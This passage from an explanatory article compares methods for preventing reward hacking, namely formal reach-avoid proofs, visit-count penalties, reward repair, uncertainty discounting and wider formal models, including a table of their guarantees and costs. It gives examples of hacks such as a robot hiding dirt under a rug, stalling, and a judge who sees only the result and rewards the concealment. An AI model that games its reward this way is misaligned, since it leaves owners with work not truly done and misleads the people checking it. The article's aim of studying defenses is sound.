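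These objections are strongest against proofs about open-ended AI systems. Dalrymple had already excluded applications that are not well understood scientifically or are hard to measure. A warehouse model can include stock levels and delivery times without any new biology, and a proof about them could cover much of what the warehouse's owner wants.

Even a perfect physical model would not settle how much varnish loss is acceptable for a cleaner floor. Ammann acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. She lists finding out and combining the preferences of everyone affected as an open challenge. Neither supporters nor critics claim to have a method for turning those preferences into a correct specification.

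### The methods compared

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | Hacks inside the envelope it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal goal with a reach-avoid proof | The machine completes the goal as written, if the model and sensors are right | A model of every symbol, and a proof of progress | Repeated payments and stalling |
| Penalty on visit counts | A lower bound on the change in true reward, if the correlation is known | A good reference policy, and some useful new behaviour | Any that the reference policy rarely shows |
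| Reward repair | A policy at least as good as the reference, under strong assumptions | Many comparisons of whole runs | Those that a judge recognises |
| Uncertainty discounting | Nothing about the true reward | Several networks and several ratings | Those on which the estimates disagree |
| Wider formal model | Limits on the probability of any harm or failure in the model | Expert modelling of a whole industry or site | Those that violate the wider specification |

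For a machine that already has a decent controller, the penalty on visit counts looks like the best first step, because it needs no list of hacks and has performed well in several simulators. It would stop the office robot from hiding dirt under a rug if the reference policy never moves rugs. Reward repair would also prevent this if the judge saw the robot hide the dirt. A judge who saw only the finished floor might prefer the run in which the robot hid the dirt, and the repair would then make the reward worse.
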